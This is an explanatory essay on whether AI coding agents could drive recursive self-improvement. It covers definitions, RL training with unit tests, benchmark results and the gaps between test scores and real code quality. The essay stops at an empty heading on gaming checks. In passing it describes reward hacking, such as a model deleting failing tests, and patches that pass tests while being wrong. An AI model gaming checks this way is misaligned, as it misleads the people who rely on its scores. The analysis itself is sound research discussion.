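# Recursive self-improvement through automated software engineering: the argument, the evidence and the doubts

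## What is being claimed, and what would have to be true?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves how AI systems are made, so that the resulting system is better at making the next improvement. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the idea since the 1960s, though for most of that time no system was close to being able to attempt it. The current version of the argument starts from programming. AI companies build their systems out of software, and AI systems now write much of that software. A better system should therefore help build a better successor, which should in turn help build an even better one, until people no longer do the important work.

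Conitzer (2026) explains in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the old and abstract idea of recursive self-improvement has come to seem plausible because current systems can program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently for long periods. The best-known statement of the claim is *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The figure was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Claude Code is a coding agent, which is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little supervision. Favaro and Clark argue that if this trend goes far enough, and there is enough computing power, it leads to a system that can design and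 develop its own successor, though they add that "we are not there yet."

The phrase then spread quickly. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI had announced it also saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, while sceptics pointed to the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that run the whole enterprise. By September, agents of the first kind had advanced considerably. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cited an OpenAI employee as saying that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, though people still directed the experiments.

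### How a language model gets made

How much AI systems can contribute to AI development by writing code depends on how much of that development is coding. A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers set during training. Building a working product from scratch takes roughly seven steps.

1. Data preparation. Engineers collect text and code, strip out duplicates and junk, and convert the rest into numbers that a network can process. Programs do nearly all of this, though somebody has to decide what counts as junk.
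2. Training code. This program lays out the network, feeds it data, measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. It has to run across thousands of chips at once. It is software through and through.
3. Trial runs. Researchers train small models to compare ideas, because a full-size run costs too much to repeat. Setting up a trial is programming. Running it takes computing power, and picking the right trial takes judgement.
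4. The final run. The same code runs at full scale, often for weeks. Chips and electricity make up most of the cost, and the software work consists largely of keeping the run alive.
5. Later training. A freshly trained model merely continues text. More training, on good answers, on people's preferences and on tasks that a program can score, turns it into an assistant or an agent. Here the software needs human examples and ratings to work on.
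6. Evaluation. Engineers write programs that test the model. Choosing the tests, and deciding whether to believe the scores, is a different kind of work.
7. The harness. This is the ordinary code around the model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and search. All of it is software, and engineers can change it without retraining anything.

AI systems already contribute to most of these steps. Even Pickering (2026), who criticizes the whole idea in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, grants that they generate and filter training data, write and debug training code, and find weaknesses during evaluation. Anthropic gives a mundane example. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag. Anthropic estimates this would normally take two or three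 days.

All seven steps involve programming, but only the training code and the harness are entirely programming, so the statement that AI is built with software is true but leaves out much of the work. Anthropic divides the work differently, into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Anthropic says Claude is strong at carrying out both but still well behind people at choosing goals in either.

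### Where the argument comes from

The connection with programming is older than the famous version of the argument. In a 1951 book review, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior once it "could do its own programming". The line is reproduced on the quotation page *recursive self-improvement*.

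Fourteen years later, Good (1965) set out the now widely cited argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013) reprints the paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and remarks that many have since questioned Good's "unquestionably".

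Even if a machine can design a better machine, we still don't know how much better it will be or how many rounds of improvement will follow. The argument for recursive self-improvement therefore needs a further assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers supplied in 2010 and called the proportionality thesis. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations, gives his wording, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". This is a claim about the world that could be false.

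The name "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, could not establish who coined it, but they credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it from 2001 and think it plausible that he invented it. Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a program designed from the start to understand and modify itself. A 2008 post, which *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises, argued that a process applied to itself in this way should either flatline or "FOOM", and would almost certainly not advance at anything like a human pace.

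Present systems don't fit that picture very well. LessWrong's entry *recursive self improvement* lists neural networks among the designs that would have a harder time improving themselves, and neural networks are what the companies now have. (Good had guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry".) The argument's starting point has also changed. Good began with a machine that outdoes everyone at everything, which by definition includes machine design. Today's argument begins with systems that are very good at programming, so its proponents still have to show that such systems would be good at machine design too.

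### Three things with one name

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least three different things. The weakest is AI that helps with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some definitions require only that a technology contribute to its own improvement, which would cover almost any technology in history. Jack Clark's "prosaic" version, in Cunningham's collection, is slightly stronger because it requires a compounding speedup in AI companies' productivity.

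A stricter meaning is that the improved system is better at improving. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is the thing under improvement in round $k$, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback on how well it did, and $I^{(k)}$ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. In ordinary self-improvement $X$ gets better and $I$ stays as it was. In the recursive kind $I$ gets better too. For *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) the defining question is likewise whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one.

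The definition in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) requires comparing the old improver with the updated one. Both start from the same system, with the same experience and budget, and each produces a successor. The updated improver passes if its successor scores higher, with the gain measured across tasks. Rising scores alone would not be enough, because a fixed improver can also produce them with more time or more chips.

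The third meaning is fully automating the building of a successor. Anthropic uses the phrase this way, and Clark elsewhere calls it the "maximalist" version.

None of these guarantees the next. In April 2026, by Anthropic's account, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. That helps an AI company a great deal, but a more reliable API does not by itself make the next Claude better at improving anything. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that a process can keep producing better agents without changing how it produces them.

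A system can become better at improving itself and still stall. Yudkowsky considers a case in which the return on work grows only with the logarithm of the work, as it would if every further gain in performance took exponentially more computing. In this case, 1,000 units of work on self-improvement return about 6.908 units (using natural logarithms). If that return is added to the original effort, the next round returns about 6.915. The system has become a better improver, which satisfies the strict definition, but in the round after that the return rises by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle" and contrasts it with a steady "combustion" and an explosion. Which of them occurs depends on how much ability each round returns for the ability put in.

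Full automation does not guarantee an explosion either. Cunningham and colleagues observe that Good and others treated it as sufficient, even though new ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

### What is the "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what "self" refers to. When Claude writes code for Anthropic, it changes the company's software but not itself, and months later the company trains a different model. Salvaggio accepts that models have become much better at tasks a program can mark right or wrong, including coding, but denies that they have therefore gained the other abilities needed to build a successor. The article cites an experiment in which AI agents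 tackled research questions from human-written papers that were not yet public, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at absorbing feedback and abandoning approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, because many copies of one model share the same training, so their ideas converge and the loop amplifies noise.

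Much of the confusion about what is being claimed goes away once the object that improves is named. For instance, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents whose "self" is the harness, the software they repeatedly rewrite while the language model inside them stays the same. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort 1,250 papers by what the system improves and by who validates the result. Salvaggio quotes their observation that every improvement loop is a bet that some signal can stand in for human judgement.

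| What improves | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | A model criticises and revises its own draft | The whole system; the gain ends with the task |
| The harness | A coding agent rewrites the software it runs on | The weights |
| The weights | A model trains on its own solutions after a filter removes the bad ones | The training method |
| The training code | Claude speeds up a program that trains a small model, in a test that Anthropic repeats at each release | The goal and the correctness checks |
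| The improver | A model rewrites the instructions for proposing changes, in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* | The rule that a rewrite must lead to better harnesses on separate validation tasks |
| The research process | Claude agents design every experiment in a project on AI safety | The problem and the scoring, which people chose |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something a whole research operation can do, with AI agents, people, automated tests and computers all taking part, so the argument does not need a single program that rewrites itself. On that reading, the "self" in Anthropic's claim is the company's research operation, and the question is whether the operation's output increases its capacity to produce more.

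The reply does not answer the other half of Salvaggio's objection. In nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues survey, a system improves against a fixed external standard and people audit the outcome. Very few systems close the loop without human review, and fewer still revise their own standard of what counts as better. The survey also separates the problem of checking a result from the prior problem of choosing what is worth checking, and its ranking of automatic checks does not help with the second. Salvaggio's objection is sound as a doubt about judgement, but much weaker as a complaint that the phrase has no meaning.

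### The five premises

With the terms fixed, the argument from automated programming comes to this:

1. Software work is a large part of AI development.
2. AI systems can learn that work, and programs can check it automatically.
3. A system that has improved in this way is a better improver.
4. The returns to further improvement do not shrink too fast.
5. Nothing outside software holds the process back.

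The case for giving software so large a share rests on a view of how AI advances. Anthropic holds that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that in between people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also attributes most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute a given level of capability requires) to many small changes that add up. But the 80% figure counts lines of code, which is a poor measure of the share of the work. If the decisions left to people take a few percent of the hours but determine whether the other hours are worth anything, then automating the code automates less of the work than it seems to.

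Code is unusually easy to check because a developer can run it and see whether it gives the right result. Companies use such tests to train models as well as to grade them. In their survey, Chen and colleagues find that systems that train on their own output do well where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrade elsewhere. The premise is therefore strongest for a task like speeding up training code and weakest for deciding what the next model ought to be.

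The process is recursive only if an improved system is also better at making improvements. This premise seems most natural in coding. *Hyperagents* (2026) explains that for a coding agent, modifying itself and evaluating the result are both coding tasks, so a gain in coding skill can carry over directly into skill at self-modification. But the paper also describes existing systems as mostly relying on a fixed improvement procedure that people wrote by hand, which limits how fast they can get better. The overlap between the two skills is also specific to coding, since an agent that gets better at designing rewards for robots does not thereby get better at rewriting itself.

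Chalmers's proportionality thesis, if true, would settle the question of returns, but most of economic history gives reason not to assume it. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has taken ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI could break this pattern if each gain in capability adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty. Whether it does depends on the relative size of the two effects, which needs to be measured.

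Cunningham and colleagues list three limits outside software: human labour for whatever the agents can't do, computing power for experiments and training, and data. Anthropic has already run into one of these limits, because human review became a bottleneck once agents produced code faster than people could read it. Amdahl's law predicts this, since the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar of any runaway growth in a finite system, where frictions normally turn the growth into an S-curve long before it approaches infinity. They also say that nobody knows at what point AI research would slow down in this way.

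The argument can fail in part. If AI systems learn to do the software work but do not get better at improving AI, companies get a very good tool and a one-time gain. If they do get better at it but returns fall off steeply, progress speeds up for a while and then settles. If returns hold but chips run short, AI progress comes to depend on how fast companies can build chip factories. The argument also assumes, beyond the five premises, that companies and governments let the process run. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that could do the research from AI that does it, since slow adoption or regulation can keep people in jobs that machines could do.

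Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which Cunningham includes in the collection, give "central" a usable meaning. A field reaches "parity" when removing its AI systems would slow it more than removing all its people. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would make it more productive. Proponents conclude from the five premises that AI development will reach parity soon and supremacy not long after. Each generation of systems would then do more of the work of building the next, and the available computing power would set the pace. People would only oversee and check the work, and would no longer be central to AI development.

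## Why do automatic tests make software a likely place to start?

To learn from its own attempts, an AI system needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and its own judgement is a poor guide. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models without outside feedback mostly cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse by trying. Human ratings work better but take time and money. Software has a cheaper alternative in unit tests, which programmers were writing long before language models existed. A unit test is a short program that checks whether a piece of code gives the expected result, and a computer can run thousands of them unattended.

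AI companies use such tests to train models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### One round of training

Suppose a round of training starts with a real repository (the code, tests and recorded history of a software project) and a user's bug report. The bug makes two of the project's tests fail, while 300 others pass. The round then runs as follows.

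1. The training system starts several identical copies of the project, each in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without affecting anything outside.
2. The model works on each copy separately. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A scoring program applies each patch to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests.
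4. A patch earns 1 if the two failing tests now pass and the other 300 still pass. Anything else earns 0.
5. The training program compares the scores and adjusts the weights, so that the steps of the successful attempts become more likely and the steps of the failed ones less likely.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, write the reward as a product of three yes-or-no conditions:

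$$r = (\text{patch applies}) \times (\text{target tests pass}) \times (\text{other tests still pass})$$

When the reward is the product of the test results, one failed test makes it zero, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else gets no reward. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) instead gave partial credit, rewarding answers to competition programming problems by the fraction of tests they passed. Some earlier work compared a patch's text with the developer's own fix, which penalises a correct repair that is written differently. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) replaced that comparison with the results of running the code.

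The scoring program also needs protection from the model, because deleting a failing test is easier than fixing a bug. The set-up in *CUA-SWE* (2026) rejects any attempt that changes the protected evaluation files. This blocks one kind of reward hacking (raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure).

### The arithmetic of a group

The usual way to turn scores into weight changes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the de facto algorithm for this kind of training. It gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

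$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Say the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces each passing attempt more strongly when passes are rare.

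If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the long attempts the company paid for. The same happens if all eight pass. Tasks therefore have to fall within a fairly narrow range of difficulty. When the model solves a task 25% of the time, about 90% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure, compared with only about 8% when it solves the task 1% of the time.

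Liang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter coding model 63 bug-fixing tasks and four attempts at each. The model failed every attempt on 47 tasks and passed every attempt on 3, so it could learn from only the other 13. Some training programs, including the one in *Scaling Up RL*, drop the tasks that a model always passes or always fails.

GRPO also gives one score to a whole attempt, which may run to a hundred steps. If the agent finds the right file early on and then ruins the patch with a careless edit, training discourages the good step along with the bad one. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) deals with this by going back to a chosen step, trying a different action there, and running the real tests to see whether the outcome changes. With the same training time, this method scored 5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO on a standard set of real bugs. It depends on returning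 to an earlier step, which is easy in software but impossible in a chemistry experiment or a sales negotiation.

### Where the tasks come from

Training requires thousands of tasks, each packaged as a verifiable environment with the task, the software needed to attempt it, and an automatic check that scores the result. Public repositories are a good source of these tasks because developers who fix a bug often add a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. A program can restore the code from before the fix and use the new test as the check.

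*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the collections have grown. SWE-Gym has 2,400 tasks from 11 Python projects, curated by hand. R2E-Gym has more than 8,000, made by working backwards from recorded code changes. SWE-rebench has over 21,000, collected automatically from GitHub. SWE-smith has 50,000 across 128 repositories, made by putting new bugs into working code.

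Newer environments require an agent to write whole programs. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that takes an existing project, writes a specification for it, hides the original code and asks an agent to rebuild the project from scratch. The pipeline accepts an environment only if the original code gets a full score and an untouched workspace gets zero. Many conversions fail this check at first, but an AI agent can repair a good share of them. In a trial on 500 repositories, repairs raised the number of usable environments from 169 to 347. The finished collection has 10,159 environments and about 2 million tests.

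The experiment that used this collection trained a smaller model on a strong model's better attempts at the tasks, without using reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score on a benchmark of building complete projects rose from 23.8% to 46.4%, and it was still increasing at the largest number of environments tried. This is decent evidence that more environments help, although some of the gain must come from having a strong model to copy.

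The method already extends to some of the work of building AI. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes 5,758 automatically constructed tasks in machine learning engineering. In each task, an agent receives data, writes a program that trains a predictive model on it, and gets a score against hidden answers. These tasks take far longer to score than a bug fix because each attempt may involve minutes or hours of training.

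### Models that write tasks for models

As a model improves, its old training tasks become too easy for it to learn from. One answer is to have models write new ones. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a single model in two roles. In the first, it explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, inserts a bug, and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer catch it. In the second, it has to fix the bug, with the removed tests as its only description of what the code should do. Automatic checks discard any bug that does not break something. The model's reward for writing a bug is highest when its attempts to fix that bug succeed only rarely.

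The model trained without human-written bug reports, and its scores rose by 10.4 percentage points on one benchmark of real issues and by 7.8 on a harder one. The same model improved less when it trained on human-written issues from the same repositories. The researchers still had to steer the bug-writer. When they told it only to introduce bugs, it tended towards trivial one-line changes, and it did better when they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo historical changes.

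SWE-growth, from November 2026, adds a teacher model. Liang and colleagues start from 101 real issues. An "injector" model writes bugs, a "student" tries to fix them, and the teacher, a separate and stronger model, attempts the ones the student gets wrong. If the student always fails and the teacher succeeds at least half the time, the student trains on the teacher's repairs. It then retries those tasks, and the ones it now sometimes solves go into reinforcement learning. The injector earns a reward for each bug that proves useful for either kind of training.

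After the initial preparation and two rounds, the student's score rose from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that Wei and colleagues also used, and from 11.0% to 17.2% on command-line tasks not used in training. Self-play without a teacher reached 29.1% and 13.1%. A simpler way of adding the teacher reached 29.9% and 14.7%, so choosing the tasks carefully added about 2 points.

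This is a small loop, since a model produces the material that trains its successor, and the successor then produces more. Meta's *CWM* (2025) describes another, in which a model went through reinforcement learning three times, and filtered attempts from the trained model became training data for the next version. But the gains from these loops level off quickly. When Liang and colleagues kept going until progress stopped, the student reached 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro with 101 starting issues and 33.3% with 1,000. On the command-line tasks, it scored slightly lower with the larger set, at 16.1% against 17.5%.

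There is also little sign that the bug-writer gets better at writing bugs the repairer can learn from, which recursion in the strict sense would require. When Wei and colleagues rewarded it only for producing valid bugs, regardless of how the repairer did on them, the results were almost as good. Training on fresh bugs from a model that was itself changing worked better than training on a fixed set of old ones.

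### From a few percent to 96

SWE-bench, now the standard measure of this kind of work, gives a model a real GitHub issue and the repository as it stood at the time, then runs the project's tests on the model's patch. When it launched in 2023, the best models solved a low single-digit percentage of the issues. Most later results are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that people have checked are solvable, drawn from 12 Python projects, so they are not strictly comparable with the early figures.

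The rise is too large for that to matter much. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists scores on the Verified subset of 58.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 74.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have almost nothing left to gain on this benchmark, and researchers have moved to harder ones. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 scores 79.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 64.6%.

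For the leading models, it is hard to say how much of this comes from training on tests, because their makers also use bigger networks, more data and better harnesses. Open models such as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B allow a rougher but more direct comparison. *SWE-TRACE* lists that model as solving 9.0% of the Verified issues. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a version that solves 61.4% after supervised training and then reinforcement learning on software tasks. The two scores come from different harnesses, but that alone would hardly explain a gap of 52 points.

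### Could enough environments automate the whole job?

Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, is among those who argue that automatic tests could make it possible to automate software engineering. If a model can learn any task that a program can score, then automating software engineering largely requires building enough good environments to cover the work. Developers can build these environments from public code, models can now do much of the building, and so far training on more environments has produced better agents.

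Wei and colleagues doubt that learning from human-written issues and tests can scale indefinitely, because they think an agent trained this way mainly replays and refines what human developers did. Their alternative is self-play, modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. They think a coding agent would also need real codebases to practise on, since a person alone with a Python interpreter could learn every quirk of Python but would never learn what those codebases contain. With them, they argue, self-play could eventually produce agents that surpass people at understanding, changing and creating software.

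Software is less like Go than the comparison suggests, because the rules of Go fully determine who has won, while a test suite checks only what somebody thought to test. It doesn't measure whether the program was worth writing or whether the next engineer will be able to maintain it. Good tests are also scarcer for larger tasks. Rebuilding an existing program is an exception, because the original's tests still apply, but a new program has no such tests until someone decides what it should do. Larger tasks also produce fewer successes to learn from. In *From Repositories to Training Environments*, the strong model got full marks on 23.0% of attempts at the smallest projects and 13.4% of attempts at the largest.

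So the argument is convincing for a large part of software engineering, though not all of it. It applies where somebody has already set the goal, which includes a lot of the work AI companies need done.

### New abilities, or steadier old ones?

Reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. If so, a recursive self-improvement loop built on it would stop at the limits of the original model.

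Single-try scores can't show whether training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it solve the same ones more often. A model that fixes a certain bug once in fifty tries and a model that can never fix it both score close to zero. Researchers distinguish them with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 2%, a single try nearly always fails, but the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds is 99%. Training that raised $p$ to 60% would greatly increase the single-try score, even though the model could already fix the bug.

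Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison across several families of models. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one try, but the original models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original model solved about 9% more problems at 128 tries. The pattern was the same on three coding benchmarks, where luck is a less likely explanation because code that passes every test is rarely a lucky guess. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked answers widened the range of problems it could solve.

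This might happen because training reinforces successful attempts, and a problem that the model never solves provides none, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. Two other papers support the pessimistic reading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 tries. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models that had seen two ways of reasoning to pick the right one for each problem, but models that had seen only one did not discover the other.

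Most of this evidence comes from small models, fairly short training and problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or tasks with many steps, might give different results.

With longer training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Up RL* kept improving for about 16,000 GPU-hours, and its coding scores rose by 13.9 percentage points. Those are single-try scores, so they show that the gains continue but not that the model can solve a wider range of problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide better evidence of that in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They built an artificial language of symbol-replacement rules, so they knew exactly what their model had seen in its original training. They then set it puzzles too long to solve one rule at a time within its output limit. The original model never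 solved the hardest puzzles, even in 1,024 tries, but after reinforcement learning it solved such puzzles reliably within 16. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid shortcut, for example turning "bae" straight into "a" instead of going through "bc". These shortcuts became common only late in training, which may be why shorter experiments miss them.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a small agent on a task with many steps, answering questions by searching. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent could solve five that the original never solved in 64 tries, and it lost one. On mathematics, which was not part of its training, it gained three and lost three. The direction of the result is interesting, but a net gain of four questions is weak evidence.

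The coding evidence is mixed. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a benchmark called SWE-PolyBench by 7.6 points with one try and 11.4 points with eight. The gap between the two rates therefore widened, which would not usually happen if training only made the model more reliable. On SWE-bench Pro the gap narrowed from 4.5 points to 3.2, and on DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, the model solved nothing before or after training. Eight tries are also far too few to show the limit of what a model can do. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined a different model's failed attempts on DeepSWE before training and found that the median one passed 86% of the required tests. Much of what training had to do there was get the model to complete partly working solutions.

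These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing skills more reliable, and that with enough training it can also combine them into procedures the original model would almost never produce. It probably doesn't teach skills whose components the model lacks. This is less of a restriction for software than it sounds, because so much of programming consists of combining familiar steps. Small gains in reliability also compound over a long task. If an agent needs 200 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, 98% reliability per step gives it about a 2% chance of success, and 99.5% gives it about 37%.

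Tasks on which a model never succeeds remain a problem. A company can get past them by having its model copy a stronger one, but the company with the best model has no stronger one to copy. Liang and colleagues replaced their teacher model with one that was slightly weaker overall than the student, solving 192 of 688 tasks against the student's 195, but that sometimes succeeded where the student failed. After training, the student solved 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before. The gain of 13 tasks is small, and a task that a model missed in testing is not necessarily one it could never solve, but the result suggests that models of similar strength can teach each other something.

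## When does a better test score not mean a better system?

The gains in those training experiments are all in test scores. Recursive self-improvement needs the systems themselves to get better, and a score can rise without that for three reasons. The tests may miss a fault. The code may work but still be code that a project's developers would reject. Or the system may have gamed the tests.

### A patch that passes and is wrong

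Take a small function that prepares training text by removing repeated lines. A user reports that it keeps both "Hello" and "hello", which should count as the same line. The developers add a test that gives the function those two lines and checks that only one comes back. A coding agent then submits this patch:

```python
def remove_duplicates(lines):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(line.lower() for line in lines))
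```

The code converts every line to lower case and removes the duplicates. It returns one line, so the new test passes. The older tests happen to use lower-case text, so they pass too, and the patch earns the full reward. But the function now converts all the text it processes to lower case, so a model trained on its output would have no examples of capital letters to learn from.

Suppose a bug in a company's text-cleaning function puts all of a new model's training text into lower case. If the company cleans its evaluation text with the same function, the model's prediction error falls, because lower-case text is easier to predict, and the bug looks like an improvement. An automated process that kept any change that improved the score would keep the bug.

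A test that checked whether the output matched the original line, including the capital letter, would have caught this. But nobody can write every such check in advance, and a few missing tests can matter a lot. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 17 complete programs from written specifications and counted a program as a success only if it passed every hidden test. Of the 121 programs that failed this standard after a full round of testing, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests. Without the few tests they failed, many of these programs would have been counted as finished.

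Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers of open-source projects often write a test to confirm one specific change, so the test may reject a correct solution that works differently.

### Working code that a project would turn down

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, whether they would merge patches written by AI agents. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the automated tests, from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which patches were which.

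The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so their judgements were fairly noisy. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under automated grading. The maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem, faults that the tests had missed.

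The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Newer models may also do better. METR found that approvals rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error. So there is good evidence that a gap between test scores and approvals exists for these models, but not that it is growing.

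Projects also have written rules. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, SWE-CC, to test whether agents follow these rules. They used Claude Opus 5 to extract rules from the documentation of 12 projects, then turned 823 of them into small programs that detect breaches. Two experienced engineers examined 150 of the programs and accepted 87%. Four models, each in two harnesses, then attempted 500 tasks. Each task required fixing an issue and packaging the fix as a complete contribution, with tests, documentation and a description.

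The agents fixed the issue in more than 80% of runs but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. About half the breaches happened while the agents were working, for instance in how they ran the tests, so a reviewer who saw only the finished contribution would have missed them.

Many of these breaches are minor. One patch to Django, a framework for building websites, passed the whole test suite but used `assertTrue` in a new test where Django's guidelines require `assertIs`. A maintainer could correct that in seconds. The agents' failure to look up the rules is more worrying. They had a link to the rules and instructions to read them, but looked for them in only 28.9% of runs. When the researchers put the rules in a local file instead, compliance rose by about 9 points, but the agents still broke about a third of the applicable rules.

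Developers also have to build on the code a project accepts. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses the histories of 140 Python projects to make 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade its work on every request, but the agent never learns the results.

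The ten agents in the study completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains of requests. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed all its hidden tests. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 66.7% of chains. Much of the drop comes from failure rates compounding over a chain. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will get through 20 requests in a row without a failure about 36% of the time, close to the 39% of chains that the agents got through without missing a request or breaking an earlier test.

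Unnoticed mistakes also made later requests harder. When all the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents scored only 1 point lower on average on their own code than on human code. After an uncaught mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. The agents rarely noticed their mistakes because they treated a request as done once their own tests passed, and those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. An AI system that improves its successors without supervision would work through a much longer chain than 20 requests.

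### Gaming the check

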